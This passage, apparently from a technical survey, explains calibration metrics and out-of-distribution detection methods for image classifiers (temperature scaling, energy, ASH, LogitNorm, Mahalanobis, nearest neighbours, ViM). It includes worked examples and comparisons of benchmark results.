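These guarantees don't cover how many OOD images the detector will catch, and they no longer hold if the ID images change. A threshold set on clean photographs can flag far more than 5% of blurred ones, so a researcher who wants the detector to accept blurred photographs of dogs has to include some in the validation set.

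### Measuring the quality of the probabilities

A detector can work with any score that ranks images well, but a person who reads "90% frog" will want the number to mean something. To compute ECE, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort predictions into 15 groups of equal width by confidence, the probability of the predicted class. They then compare average confidence with accuracy in each group:

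ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

n_m is the number of predictions in group m, and n is the total. For example, suppose 100 predictions fall into two groups. In the first, 72 of 80 predictions are correct, so accuracy is 90%. Average confidence is 95%, so the gap is 5 points. In the second, 14 of 20 are correct, so accuracy is 70%. Average confidence is 60%, so the gap is 10 points. ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

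If all 100 predictions were in a single group, confidence would average 88% and accuracy 86%, so ECE would be only 2 points. The classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and these errors partly cancel when the groups are combined. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same grouping.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score need no groups. For n images,

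NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln p(correct class)

Brier = (1/n) Σ_images Σ_classes (p_k − y_k)²

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. Lower is better for both. Recall the classifier that gave "frog" 86% and shared the rest equally among the other classes. If the image is a frog, its NLL is 0.15 and its Brier score is 0.02. If it is a bird, they are 4.15 and 1.71. Had the classifier been 98% sure of the frog, the same mistake would have cost 6.02 and 1.95. The Brier score can't exceed 2, but NLL has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate it.

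Unlike ECE, both measures also improve with accuracy and informative confidence, so neither measures calibration alone. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses both to check that its conclusions do not depend on the choice of ECE, and other papers could sensibly do the same.

### Why temperature scaling repairs calibration but not detection

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were often overconfident, and they offer an explanation. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by making its predictions more confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all ten logits by one number T before the softmax:

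p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z₁₀ / T))

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the earlier example with a frog logit of 6 and the others at 0, setting T = 1.5 reduces the 6 to 4 and lowers the frog probability from 98% to 86%. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. The researcher chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out ID images, without retraining the network.

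Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the ECE of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 4.5% to 0.5% in experiments from 2017. It remains a standard baseline, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes it as arguably the most common calibration method.

Temperature scaling has a much smaller effect on OOD detection. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results of Zhang and colleagues, the near-OOD AUROC of MSP was 88.03% before temperature scaling and 88.09% after it. The far-OOD AUROC rose from 90.73% to 90.97%. Both changes are smaller than the standard deviation over the three training runs. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, which temperature scaling mostly preserves even though it changes their values a great deal.

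With two classes, changing the temperature T would not change how images rank by top probability. With ten, it can, because the top probability also depends on how the other logits are spread. Suppose one image has a single serious rival class, one logit unit behind the leader, and a second image has a leading class 3.3 units ahead of all nine others. At T = 1, their top probabilities are 73% and 75%, so the second image is slightly less uncertain. At T = 2, they are 62% and 37%, so it is much more uncertain. The OpenOOD figures suggest that such reversals make little difference overall on CIFAR-10.

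Good calibration is not evidence of good OOD detection. Ray and Srivastava (2026) report in *VOLTA* that their own method had an ECE of 1.0% on CIFAR-10, the lowest in their comparison, and an AUROC of 80% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. A classifier with a different kind of output layer had an ECE above 4% but an AUROC of 86%. Temperature scaling could probably reduce the second classifier's calibration error, but improving the first one's detection would require a score that ranks the images differently.

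## Scoring images from the classifier's outputs

The simplest way to rank images differently is to keep the trained classifier and change the formula that turns its ten logits into a score. Four formulas are common. With the signs used below, a higher score means more uncertainty.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| MSP | 1 − max p_k |
| Softmax entropy | −Σ p_k ln p_k |
| Maximum logit | −max z_k |
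| Energy | −ln Σ exp(z_k) |

Unlike MSP and entropy, maximum logit and energy also depend on the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Suppose a frog photograph produces a frog logit of 6 and nine logits of 0, and a house number produces a frog logit of 2 and nine logits of −4. The gaps are the same, so both images get a frog probability of 97.8%:

photograph: e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9) = 403.4 / 412.4

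house number: e² / (e² + 9e⁻⁴) = 7.39 / 7.55

The MSP score is 0.022 for both images. The energy is −ln 412.4 = −6.02 for the photograph and −ln 7.55 = −2.02 for the house number, so energy separates them. Energy works in practice only if unfamiliar images tend to produce lower logits.

Energy and maximum logit are closely related:

ln Σ exp(z_k) = max z_k − ln(max p_k)

With ten classes, the top probability lies between 0.1 and 1, so the last term adds between 0 and 2.30. If the largest logits vary much more than that from image to image, the two scores rank the images in nearly the same order.

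The same identity shows a drawback of energy. If two images have the same maximum logit, the one with the less confident prediction has lower energy and so appears more in-distribution. If the photograph's dog logit rises from 0 to 6, its energy falls from −6.02 to −6.70, although the network now gives frog and dog equal probability. Its MSP score, by contrast, rises to 0.50. MSP is therefore the safer choice if the score will also be used to detect misclassified images.

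ODIN, an older and more elaborate score, makes two changes to MSP. It applies temperature scaling with a large T, and it shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ln max p_k(x; T))

The score is then the MSP of the shifted image x′ at temperature T. The shift is meant to raise the top probability more for ID images than for OOD images. At a very high temperature, the top probability is roughly 1/10 + (max z_k − mean z) / (10T), so the ranking depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit and no longer on how close the second-largest logit is. ODIN takes more compute than the other scores because it needs a backward pass to find the direction of the shift and a second forward pass to score the shifted image.

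Zhang and colleagues compared these scores and several related methods in 2023. The table gives their AUROCs in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 | 74.75 | 89.47 |
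| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 | 74.62 | 91.54 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.82 | 96.00 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, maximum logit and energy are about half a point worse than MSP on near-OOD images and about half a point better on far-OOD images. They have a clearer advantage on ImageNet-1K (the full 1,000-class dataset), where they beat MSP by more than four points on far-OOD images.

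*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* reproduces OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 results as averages over all six OOD sets. Energy and MSP have nearly the same AUROC, 90.0% and 89.8%, but their FPR95 figures, with OOD as the positive class, are 48% and 37%. Some OOD images evidently produce large logits, so energy ranks them among the images most likely to be in-distribution.

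### Changing the features before computing the score

ReAct, DICE and ASH change how the network computes logits from features, and then usually compute the energy from those logits. In an unmodified network, the logit for class k is w_k · h + b_k, where h is the feature vector, w_k holds one weight per feature and b_k is a constant.

ReAct caps each feature at a limit c, replacing h_i with min(h_i, c). OOD images sometimes produce a few abnormally large features, which can raise a logit enough for the image to be scored as ID. The experimenter sets c at a high percentile of the feature values that ID images produce.

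DICE changes the weights instead. For each class, it multiplies every weight by the corresponding feature's average value on the training images, which gives that feature's typical contribution to the logit. It keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the rest to zero, so features that normally contribute little can't add up to a large logit on an unfamiliar image.

ASH, short for activation shaping, removes most of the features of each image separately. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe three versions. Take a feature vector with only four entries, 6, 2, 1 and 1, and remove the lower half:

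- ASH-P leaves the surviving values as they are, giving 6, 2, 0, 0.
- ASH-B divides the original total of 10 equally among the survivors, giving 5, 5, 0, 0.
- ASH-S multiplies the survivors by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the total before pruning and s₂ the total after it. Here the factor is exp(10/8) = 3.49, giving 20.9, 7.0, 0, 0.

On CIFAR-10, Djurisic and colleagues got their best results with ASH by removing 95% of the 342 features of a DenseNet-101, which leaves about 17. ASH needs no statistics from the training data, but someone still has to choose the percentage.

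All three methods can change the predicted class. For instance, ReAct lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 73.8% when Djurisic and colleagues used the altered features for classification as well as scoring. An experimenter can avoid this loss by classifying with the original logits and using the altered ones only for the score.

### Why ASH leads on ImageNet and fails on CIFAR-10

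In Zhang and colleagues' results, ASH has the best AUROC of any post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC is more than 12 points lower than MSP's for both. DICE also does badly on CIFAR-10, with a near-OOD AUROC of 78.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a consistent winner partly to researchers' uneven evaluation of their methods.

Other experiments show that pruning features can work on small images with only ten classes. Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH clearly beat both MSP and energy on CIFAR-10. They used a DenseNet-101, so the architecture might explain the result. However, in *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-18, as OpenOOD does, and ASH-S again beat both. Both groups tested on SVHN, Textures, Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, all of which differ plainly from CIFAR-10. The table shows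 AUROCs in percent.

| CIFAR-10 test | Network | MSP | Energy | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, near-OOD | ResNet-18 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 75.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, far-OOD | ResNet-18 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 78.5 |
| Djurisic and colleagues, six sets | DenseNet-101 | 92.5 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| Hassan and colleagues, six sets | ResNet-18 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| Hassan and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 88.2 | 90.1 | 87.6 |

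The choice of OOD images explains part of the reversal. On CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set, ASH also came last of the three in the experiment by Hassan and colleagues, but it was only 0.6 points worse than MSP, compared with 12.8 points in OpenOOD.

Differences in the OOD images can't explain the far-OOD result either. Both far-OOD tests include SVHN, Textures and Places365, on which Hassan and colleagues report AUROCs of 98.8%, 96.4% and 88.1% for ASH. If ASH had done equally well on these sets in OpenOOD, its AUROC on MNIST, the only other set, would have had to be about 31% for the average to be 78.5%. An AUROC that low would mean that ASH usually scored handwritten digits as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 photographs.

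Pruning itself may be another cause. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) argues from a mathematical analysis of ASH that scaling separates ID from OOD energies, while pruning makes them overlap more. Its method, SCALE, therefore multiplies all features by exp(s₁/s₂) and removes none. Experiments only partly support this argument. Hassan and colleagues found SCALE slightly better than ASH on the six sets and one point better on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, but 1.4 points worse on the six sets with a DenseNet-101. Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning without scaling raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 95.2%.

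The version of ASH made little difference in their experiments, where ASH-B was only 0.6 points behind ASH-S on CIFAR-10. A poor pruning percentage is also unlikely to explain a gap this large, because OpenOOD tunes the settings on validation images.

A better explanation is that the features of OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks have misleading lengths, where the length ‖h‖ of a feature vector h is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests the effect of this length under the OpenOOD protocol by replacing h with h / ‖h‖^α. With α = 0, h is unchanged, and with α = 1 (full normalisation), every feature vector has the same length. On CIFAR-10, this kind of normalisation raised the AUROC of ASH, averaged over all six OOD sets, from 77.4% to 88.0%. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, full normalisation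 lowered it from 89.3% to 66.4%.

So feature length helps to identify OOD images on ImageNet-200 but makes them harder to identify on CIFAR-10. Energy responds strongly to feature length, and ASH-S also multiplies the surviving features by a factor that varies between images. If that factor tends to be larger for OOD images than for ID images, ASH makes OOD images look more like ID images. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because normalisation also raised MSP's AUROC from 89.8% to 92.0%, leaving ASH still about four points behind.

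Such properties of the features may depend on how the network was trained. Hassan and colleagues' ResNet-18 was 93.9% accurate and OpenOOD's networks were 95.1% accurate, so they were not trained with the same recipe. When Zhang and colleagues added AugMix to the training on ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of ASH rose by 4.0 points and that of MSP by 1.5, which is direct evidence that training affects ASH more than MSP. ASH and ReAct also did much worse on vision transformers, whose features differ from those of convolutional networks.

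Anyone who includes ASH in a CIFAR-10 comparison should therefore run it on the same trained networks as the new method. Its published scores differ so much (96.6% in one paper, 75.3% in another) that the choice of which to copy could decide which method comes out ahead. The same applies to ODIN, which was about four points better than MSP in the six-set test by Hassan and colleagues but worse than MSP in OpenOOD.

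### LogitNorm: removing the reward for large logits

As Guo and colleagues pointed out, ordinary training rewards increasing confidence, so it encourages large logits. In the earlier example with a frog logit of 6 and nine zeros, doubling all the logits reduces the loss on a frog photograph from 0.022 to 0.00006, even though the network is no better at recognizing frogs. The resulting overconfidence can extend to OOD images.

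LogitNorm prevents this by dividing the logits by their length before computing the loss:

loss = −ln [exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ exp(z_k / (τ‖z‖))]

Here y is the correct class, ‖z‖ is the length of the logit vector and τ is a fixed constant that controls how confident the predictions can become. Doubling all the logits no longer changes the loss, so the network can reduce it only by changing their relative sizes, for example by raising the frog logit without raising the others. The same normalisation applies at test time.

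In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues, LogitNorm beat MSP with ordinary training by 4.3 points on near-OOD images and 6.0 points on far-OOD images. LogitNorm averaged 95.3% over the six sets, while MSP reached 92.0% when the experimenters normalised the features of an ordinary network at test time. Changing the training therefore improves detection more than normalising the features afterwards.

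LogitNorm's benefit did not fully carry over to ImageNet-1K, where it was 1.4 points worse than MSP on near-OOD images and worse than ASH on both near- and far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for training methods in general and suggest that such methods may need larger networks or longer training on large datasets.

### Outlier Exposure: training on images from outside

Outlier Exposure shows the network OOD images during training and teaches it to spread its predictions evenly over the ten classes. Its loss has two parts:

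loss = average over ID images of [−ln p_y] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/10) Σ ln p_k]

The constant λ sets the weight of the second part, which has a minimum of ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten probabilities are 10%. If the network classifies an outlier as a frog with 97.8% confidence and spreads the remainder evenly over the other nine classes, the value is 5.42. Training can reduce this penalty only by making the network less confident about the outlier.

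Outlier Exposure needs a large collection of images known not to belong to any CIFAR-10 class, but these images need no class labels. OpenOOD uses TIN-597 for this. Outlier Exposure had the best near-OOD AUROC of any method in the CIFAR-10 comparison, 6.8 points above MSP, but its accuracy was 0.4 points lower. On far-OOD images, its AUROC was 5.3 points above MSP's but slightly below that of LogitNorm, which was trained without outliers.

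Training on outside images doesn't guarantee such a result. Three other methods that trained on TIN-597 had near-OOD AUROCs between 88.7% and 91.0%, and the weakest was less than a point above MSP. How a method uses the outliers clearly matters, but we can't tell how much from a comparison with methods that had no outliers.

Two comparisons with Outlier Exposure are fair. One gives every method the same outliers to see which uses them best. The other compares Outlier Exposure with ordinary training to measure how much the outliers would help someone who could collect them. A new method that trains only on CIFAR-10 is best compared with LogitNorm, and a lower AUROC than Outlier Exposure doesn't mean its idea is worse. Reporting CIFAR-100 separately also helps, because Tiny ImageNet shares its source with TIN-597.

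Many post-hoc methods also use a little outside information, because OpenOOD tunes them on its validation outliers. Two methods from 2026 choose a setting from ID images alone.

### Catalyst: using what pooling discards

A ResNet produces its feature vector by pooling, which averages each channel over a small grid of positions. For a CIFAR-10 image in a ResNet-18, the grid is 4 by 4. A channel with a value of 8 at one position and 0 at the other 15 has the same average, 0.5, as a channel with 0.5 everywhere. Pooling therefore removes the difference between a strong local response and a weak response across the whole image.

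Catalyst recovers some of this information. Hassan and colleagues take the maximum m_i of each channel before pooling, cap it at c, and add the results over all channels. They then multiply the energy by this sum:

γ = Σ min(m_i, c)

S = −γ × ln Σ exp(z_k)

They also tried the standard deviation or mean of each channel instead of the maximum. They assume that γ tends to be larger for ID images, so that multiplying by γ widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. To choose c, they add random noise to ID validation images and use the noisy copies as stand-ins for OOD images.

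On the six-set CIFAR-10 test with a ResNet-18, Catalyst had an AUROC of 97.1%, which is 5.8 points above MSP and 2.9 above energy. Combined with ReAct, it reached 97.6%. The paper's headline 32.87% reduction in FPR95 is relative, from 19.7% for the best earlier combination, ReAct with DICE, to 13.2%. The paper also claims a 28% reduction for the DenseNet-101, but this is relative to ASH. ReAct with DICE did better than ASH on that network, and the reduction relative to that combination is 18%.

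The test also makes large margins easier to achieve, because it includes LSUN-R, whose images have resizing artefacts, and has no near-OOD set. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, Catalyst raised the AUROC of energy only from 90.1% to 90.4%. Some versions lowered the AUROC. For example, it fell from 88.2% to 71.9% when Hassan and colleagues computed γ from the channel means and combined it with MSP. They attribute the weak near-OOD results to the network producing similar features for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

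Hassan and colleagues chose not to use OpenOOD, partly because it tunes methods on real outliers. This objection is reasonable, but they also claim a 33% advantage over a method called NCI by comparing their own CIFAR-10 figure with one from the NCI paper, which used OpenOOD settings. The two figures come from different test images, so their ratio is weak evidence about the methods.

### FOLD: local flatness as a score

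*Flatness* describes how slowly the slope of a function changes around a point. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* measures it for the log-sum-exp of the logits, ln Σ exp(z_k), first with respect to the network's weights. For CIFAR-10 networks, this function was much flatter on ID images, where the largest curvature was about 200, than on near-OOD images (about 1,200) or far-OOD images (about 3,400).

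Computing that curvature for every image would be slow, so the paper's detector, FOLD, measures it with respect to the normalised features instead. The last layer is linear, which reduces the score to a short formula:

S = Σ p_k ‖w_k‖² − ‖Σ p_k w_k‖²

As before, w_k is the weight vector of class k, and the probabilities p_k come from the normalised features. The formula gives the spread of the class weight vectors around their average, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and grows when the probability is divided among classes with very different weight vectors. FOLD is similar to entropy, but it also accounts for how similar the competing classes are.

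Under the OpenOOD protocol, FOLD had an average AUROC of 92.5% over the six OOD sets for CIFAR-10, compared with 89.8% for MSP and 90.0% for energy. FOLD's FPR95 was 29%, eight points lower than MSP's.

The paper's control experiments suggest that flatness contributes little to this gain on CIFAR-10. Without normalisation, FOLD had an AUROC of 89.7%, slightly below MSP. With full normalisation, plain MSP reached 92.0%, half a point below FOLD. A version that measured curvature with respect to the logits, and so ignored the class weight vectors, did as well as the full method. The evidence for the flatness term is stronger on ImageNet-200, where FOLD with partial normalisation had an AUROC of 88.7% and the best version of MSP 88.3%, but the difference is still small. A new score of this kind should be compared with MSP on normalised features as well as with ordinary MSP.

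FOLD's one setting, α, controls the amount of normalisation, and the paper proposes a way to choose it without outliers. For each ID validation image, the experimenter removes the logit of the correct class, as if the network had never learned that class, and treats the result as an OOD example. The experimenter then chooses the α that best separates the original images from their masked copies. This procedure matched the fixed setting's result on CIFAR-10 and was 1.4 points worse on ImageNet-1K.

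Catalyst and FOLD treat feature size in opposite ways. Catalyst with channel means multiplies the energy score by the capped total of the features and improves on energy alone by 1.6 points on its six sets, while FOLD works best on CIFAR-10 when every feature vector has the same length. Each paper used its own networks and OOD images, so running both methods on the same trained networks, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as separate tests, would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or the images.

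## Measuring distance from the training data in feature space

The ten logits of a classifier show how an image compares with each class. They do not directly show whether the image resembles anything in the training set. Distance methods test for that resemblance, and they leave the trained network unchanged:

1. Run the CIFAR-10 training images through the network and keep their feature vectors, or a summary such as the average vector of each class.
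2. Compute the feature vector of the test image and measure how far it lies from the stored vectors or the summary.
3. Use that distance as the uncertainty score.

An image of a house number should then get a high score if its features lie far from those of the training images, even if the network confidently classifies it as a frog. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the features will be far apart, so DDU adds constraints during training. The methods below use whatever features the network has learned, and differ in what they store and how they measure distance.

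### The Mahalanobis distance

Features vary more in some directions than in others, so the same displacement can be normal in one direction and very unusual in another. Suppose feature vectors had only two entries, which vary independently, and the features of frog photographs had a variance of 4 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second. One test image lies 2 units from the frog average along the first entry, and another lies 2 units away along the second. By ordinary distance they are equally far from the average. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared displacement by the variance:

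first image: 2² / 4 = 1

second image: 2² / 0.25 = 16

The first image is one standard deviation from the average, like many real frogs. The second is four standard deviations away.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this idea to trained classifiers. They compute the average feature vector μ_k of each class and one covariance matrix C for all classes:

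C = (1/N) Σ (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

Here h_i is the feature vector of training image i, y_i is its class and N is 50,000. The matrix records how much each feature varies around its class average and how the features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

MD_k(h) = (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

S = min MD_k(h)

If we multiply out the distance, we can see what it adds to the softmax:

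MD_k(h) = hᵀC⁻¹h − 2μ_kᵀC⁻¹h + μ_kᵀC⁻¹μ_k

If each class followed a Gaussian distribution with covariance C, and the classes were equally common, the class probabilities would be a softmax of −½MD_k. The quadratic term in h is the same for all ten classes, so it cancels, leaving logits that are linear in h, like those of an ordinary classifier. But the quadratic term grows fastest as a feature vector moves away from the data, so the distance keeps information that the probabilities lose.

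Lee and colleagues reason from this equivalence that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. The argument is only suggestive, because classes that aren't Gaussian can also lead to a softmax. It has some experimental support, since assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax. This shows that the class averages and C summarize the features well enough to tell classes apart, but it is little evidence about the regions far from every class, where OOD images should be.

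### Relative Mahalanobis: subtracting what all classes share

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examines why the method does badly on near-OOD images by splitting the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the OOD images lay farther out than the ID images only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, which added a large amount to every score without helping to tell the groups apart.

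A rough calculation shows how much harm this can do. If 512 features were perfectly Gaussian, the squared distance of an ID image from its class average would have a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. Suppose an OOD image has an extra squared distance of 32, all of it in nine directions. A score that used all 512 directions would have an AUROC of only about 75%, compared with about 99% for a score that used just those nine.

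Ren and colleagues remove most of the useless part by fitting a second Gaussian to the whole training set without its labels, with average μ₀ and covariance C₀. They subtract the distance to it:

RMD_k(h) = MD_k(h) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)

The score is again the minimum over the classes. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the frog average equals the overall average. Suppose also that the classes do not differ in the first entry, so its overall variance is also 4, but differ widely in the second, where the overall variance is 6.25. The first image gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the second gets 16 − 0.64 = 15.36. The subtraction removes the contribution of the first entry, where all classes look alike, and keeps nearly all of the contribution of the second, which is informative.

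It also makes the score insensitive to many of the ways an image's features can be unusual. C₀ equals C plus the covariance of the ten class averages, and ten points can vary in at most nine independent directions, so the relative distance depends on at most nine combinations of the 512 features.

The relative distance raised the AUROC from 88.5% to 89.7% for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, while MSP reached 89.3%. The gain was larger with the datasets reversed, from 74.9% to 81.0%. The relative distance was also more stable on a genomics benchmark, where the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66% to 53% as training continued, although the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

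### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales the feature vector of each training image to length 1 and stores it, then scales the test image's feature vector the same way. The score is the distance from the test vector to the k-th closest stored vector. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the closest one prevents a single odd training image from giving an OOD image a low score.

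After feature vectors are scaled to unit length, only their direction matters. The vectors (3, 1) and (30, 10) become identical, and any two vectors at right angles are √2 apart. This suits the CIFAR-10 networks in OpenOOD, whose feature lengths cause errors in methods such as ASH.

Storing and searching the training features takes memory and time. For a ResNet-18, 50,000 feature vectors of 512 numbers take about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number, while ten class averages and one covariance matrix take about 1 megabyte. The difference hardly matters on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour search could make scoring slower by orders of magnitude, and they warn that stored training features are open to privacy attacks.

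Ramalho and Miranda (2019) had tried neighbour distances earlier on ImageNet, in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*. For detecting the classifier's own mistakes, the average distance to 200 neighbours had an AUROC of 77%, compared with 84% for softmax confidence. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that the misclassified images were still close to the training data, but that the network couldn't tell the classes apart there. A small network trained on both the neighbours and the softmax confidence reached 86%. A researcher who needs one score for both errors and OOD images should therefore not rely on distance alone.

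Other methods also try to follow the shape of a class more closely than a Gaussian can. *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) uses two crescent-shaped classes to show that a Gaussian treats the empty hollow of a crescent as part of the class. Its score counts the pairs of training images in a class for which the test image is no farther from either member than the members are from each other. A higher count means the test image is more central to the class. The method measures distance along paths through densely populated regions, so the hollow no longer counts as central. Because a CIFAR-10 class has about 12.5 million pairs, the paper also proposes using a small selection of points.

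### ViM: the part of the features outside the main subspace

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a distance with the logits. The experimenter finds the directions in which the training features vary most, which together form the main subspace. A test image's feature vector then splits into a part inside this subspace and a remainder r outside it. ID images should have a small remainder, because the subspace was chosen to fit them. The score adds the length of the remainder to the energy:

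S = α‖r‖ − ln Σ exp(z_k)

The constant α brings the two terms to a similar scale by making the average of α‖r‖ over the training images equal the average largest logit. In the original formulation, α‖r‖ is an eleventh logit for a "virtual" OOD class, and the score is the softmax probability of that class. Both versions rank images identically.

ViM can separate two images that have the same energy. Suppose both have an energy of −6.02, the value for the confident frog prediction in the previous section. If α‖r‖ is 5 for the first and 9 for the second, their ViM scores are −1.02 and 2.98.

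### Results under the OpenOOD protocol

Zhang and colleagues compared the four methods on the same networks in 2023. The table shows AUROCs in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
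| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 72.08 | 92.68 |

On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc method in the comparison, and ViM had the best far-OOD result. The plain Mahalanobis distance was worse than MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Its near-OOD results also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three runs, compared with 0.3 for the relative version.

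Digits and textures may produce unusual feature combinations outside the main subspace, while CIFAR-100 photographs may mostly reuse the features that CIFAR-10 photographs produce. This would explain ViM's pattern of results, because the remainder outside that subspace would help detect digits and textures but add little for CIFAR-100.

Most of the nearest-neighbour method's improvement may come from normalising the features rather than from measuring distance. Its AUROC averaged over all six OOD sets is 92.2%, compared with 92.0% for plain MSP on normalised features. LogitNorm, which changes the training, still does better than any of the four methods on both groups.

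### Why the original Mahalanobis results looked stronger

In 2018 Lee and colleagues reported that, for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a ResNet-34, their plain distance computed from the final features reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. Two additions to the method raised the AUROC to 99.1%.

One was input perturbation, as in ODIN, except that the perturbation reduces the distance to the nearest class instead of raising the top probability. This alone raised the AUROC to 98.3%. The other was a weighted sum of distances from several layers of the network, which alone raised it to 98.4%.

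The two additions require choosing the size of the shift and the weight of each layer. Lee and colleagues chose these using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset being tested. Zhang and colleagues list the paper among those that tuned on test samples, although the tuning images were separate from those used for the final figures. Both sets came from the same source, so the detector tested on house numbers had already been tuned on other images of house numbers.

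To measure the effect of this, Lee and colleagues tuned the method again on adversarial images, which are ID images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. The AUROC on SVHN fell to 95.5%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the detector detected 76% of the SVHN images instead of 96%. It still did better than ODIN, which had an AUROC of 86.5% when tuned the same way, lower than MSP's.

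The test images probably helped as well. The paper reports 99.5% on Tiny ImageNet, and its early layers often detected those images better than the final features did. Early layers respond to edges and fine texture, so they would be expected to do well if the images had the resizing artefacts that led Zhang and colleagues to exclude TIN-R. Lee and colleagues did not test their CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100.

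In OpenOOD, the version of Mahalanobis that uses several layers had AUROCs of 60.4% on near-OOD and 73.9% on far-OOD images, far below those of the plain distance. Anyone who cites "Mahalanobis" as a baseline should say which version they used and how they chose its settings.

### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

The most direct fix is to scale every feature vector to length 1, as in the nearest-neighbour method, before computing the averages and C. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) attribute the Mahalanobis method's uneven results to large differences in feature length, which violate the Gaussian assumption. If frog photographs have similar feature directions but very different lengths, the fitted Gaussian stretches along that direction, and distances along it come out too small. Scaling improved the method consistently across 44 models at ImageNet scale.

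The choice of model can matter even more than it does in these results. On ImageNet-1K, the plain distance has a near-OOD AUROC of 55% with a ResNet-50 and 79% with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both figures are from Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*.

Two other refinements modify the distance score itself. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix and reports better near-OOD detection under OpenOOD for both the plain and the relative distance. *MahaVar* (2026) normalises the features and uses the distances to all classes instead of only the smallest. It is motivated by neural collapse, the tendency of well-trained classifiers to cluster each class's features tightly around their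 average and to spread those averages evenly. A typical frog is then close to one class and far from the other nine. Suppose its squared distance is 10 to the frog class and 100 to each of the others, while an out-of-distribution apple is at 10 from its nearest class and 30 from each of the others. The smallest distance is the same for both images, but the distances vary much more for the frog. NCI, the method that Hassan and colleagues compared with Catalyst, also builds on neural collapse.

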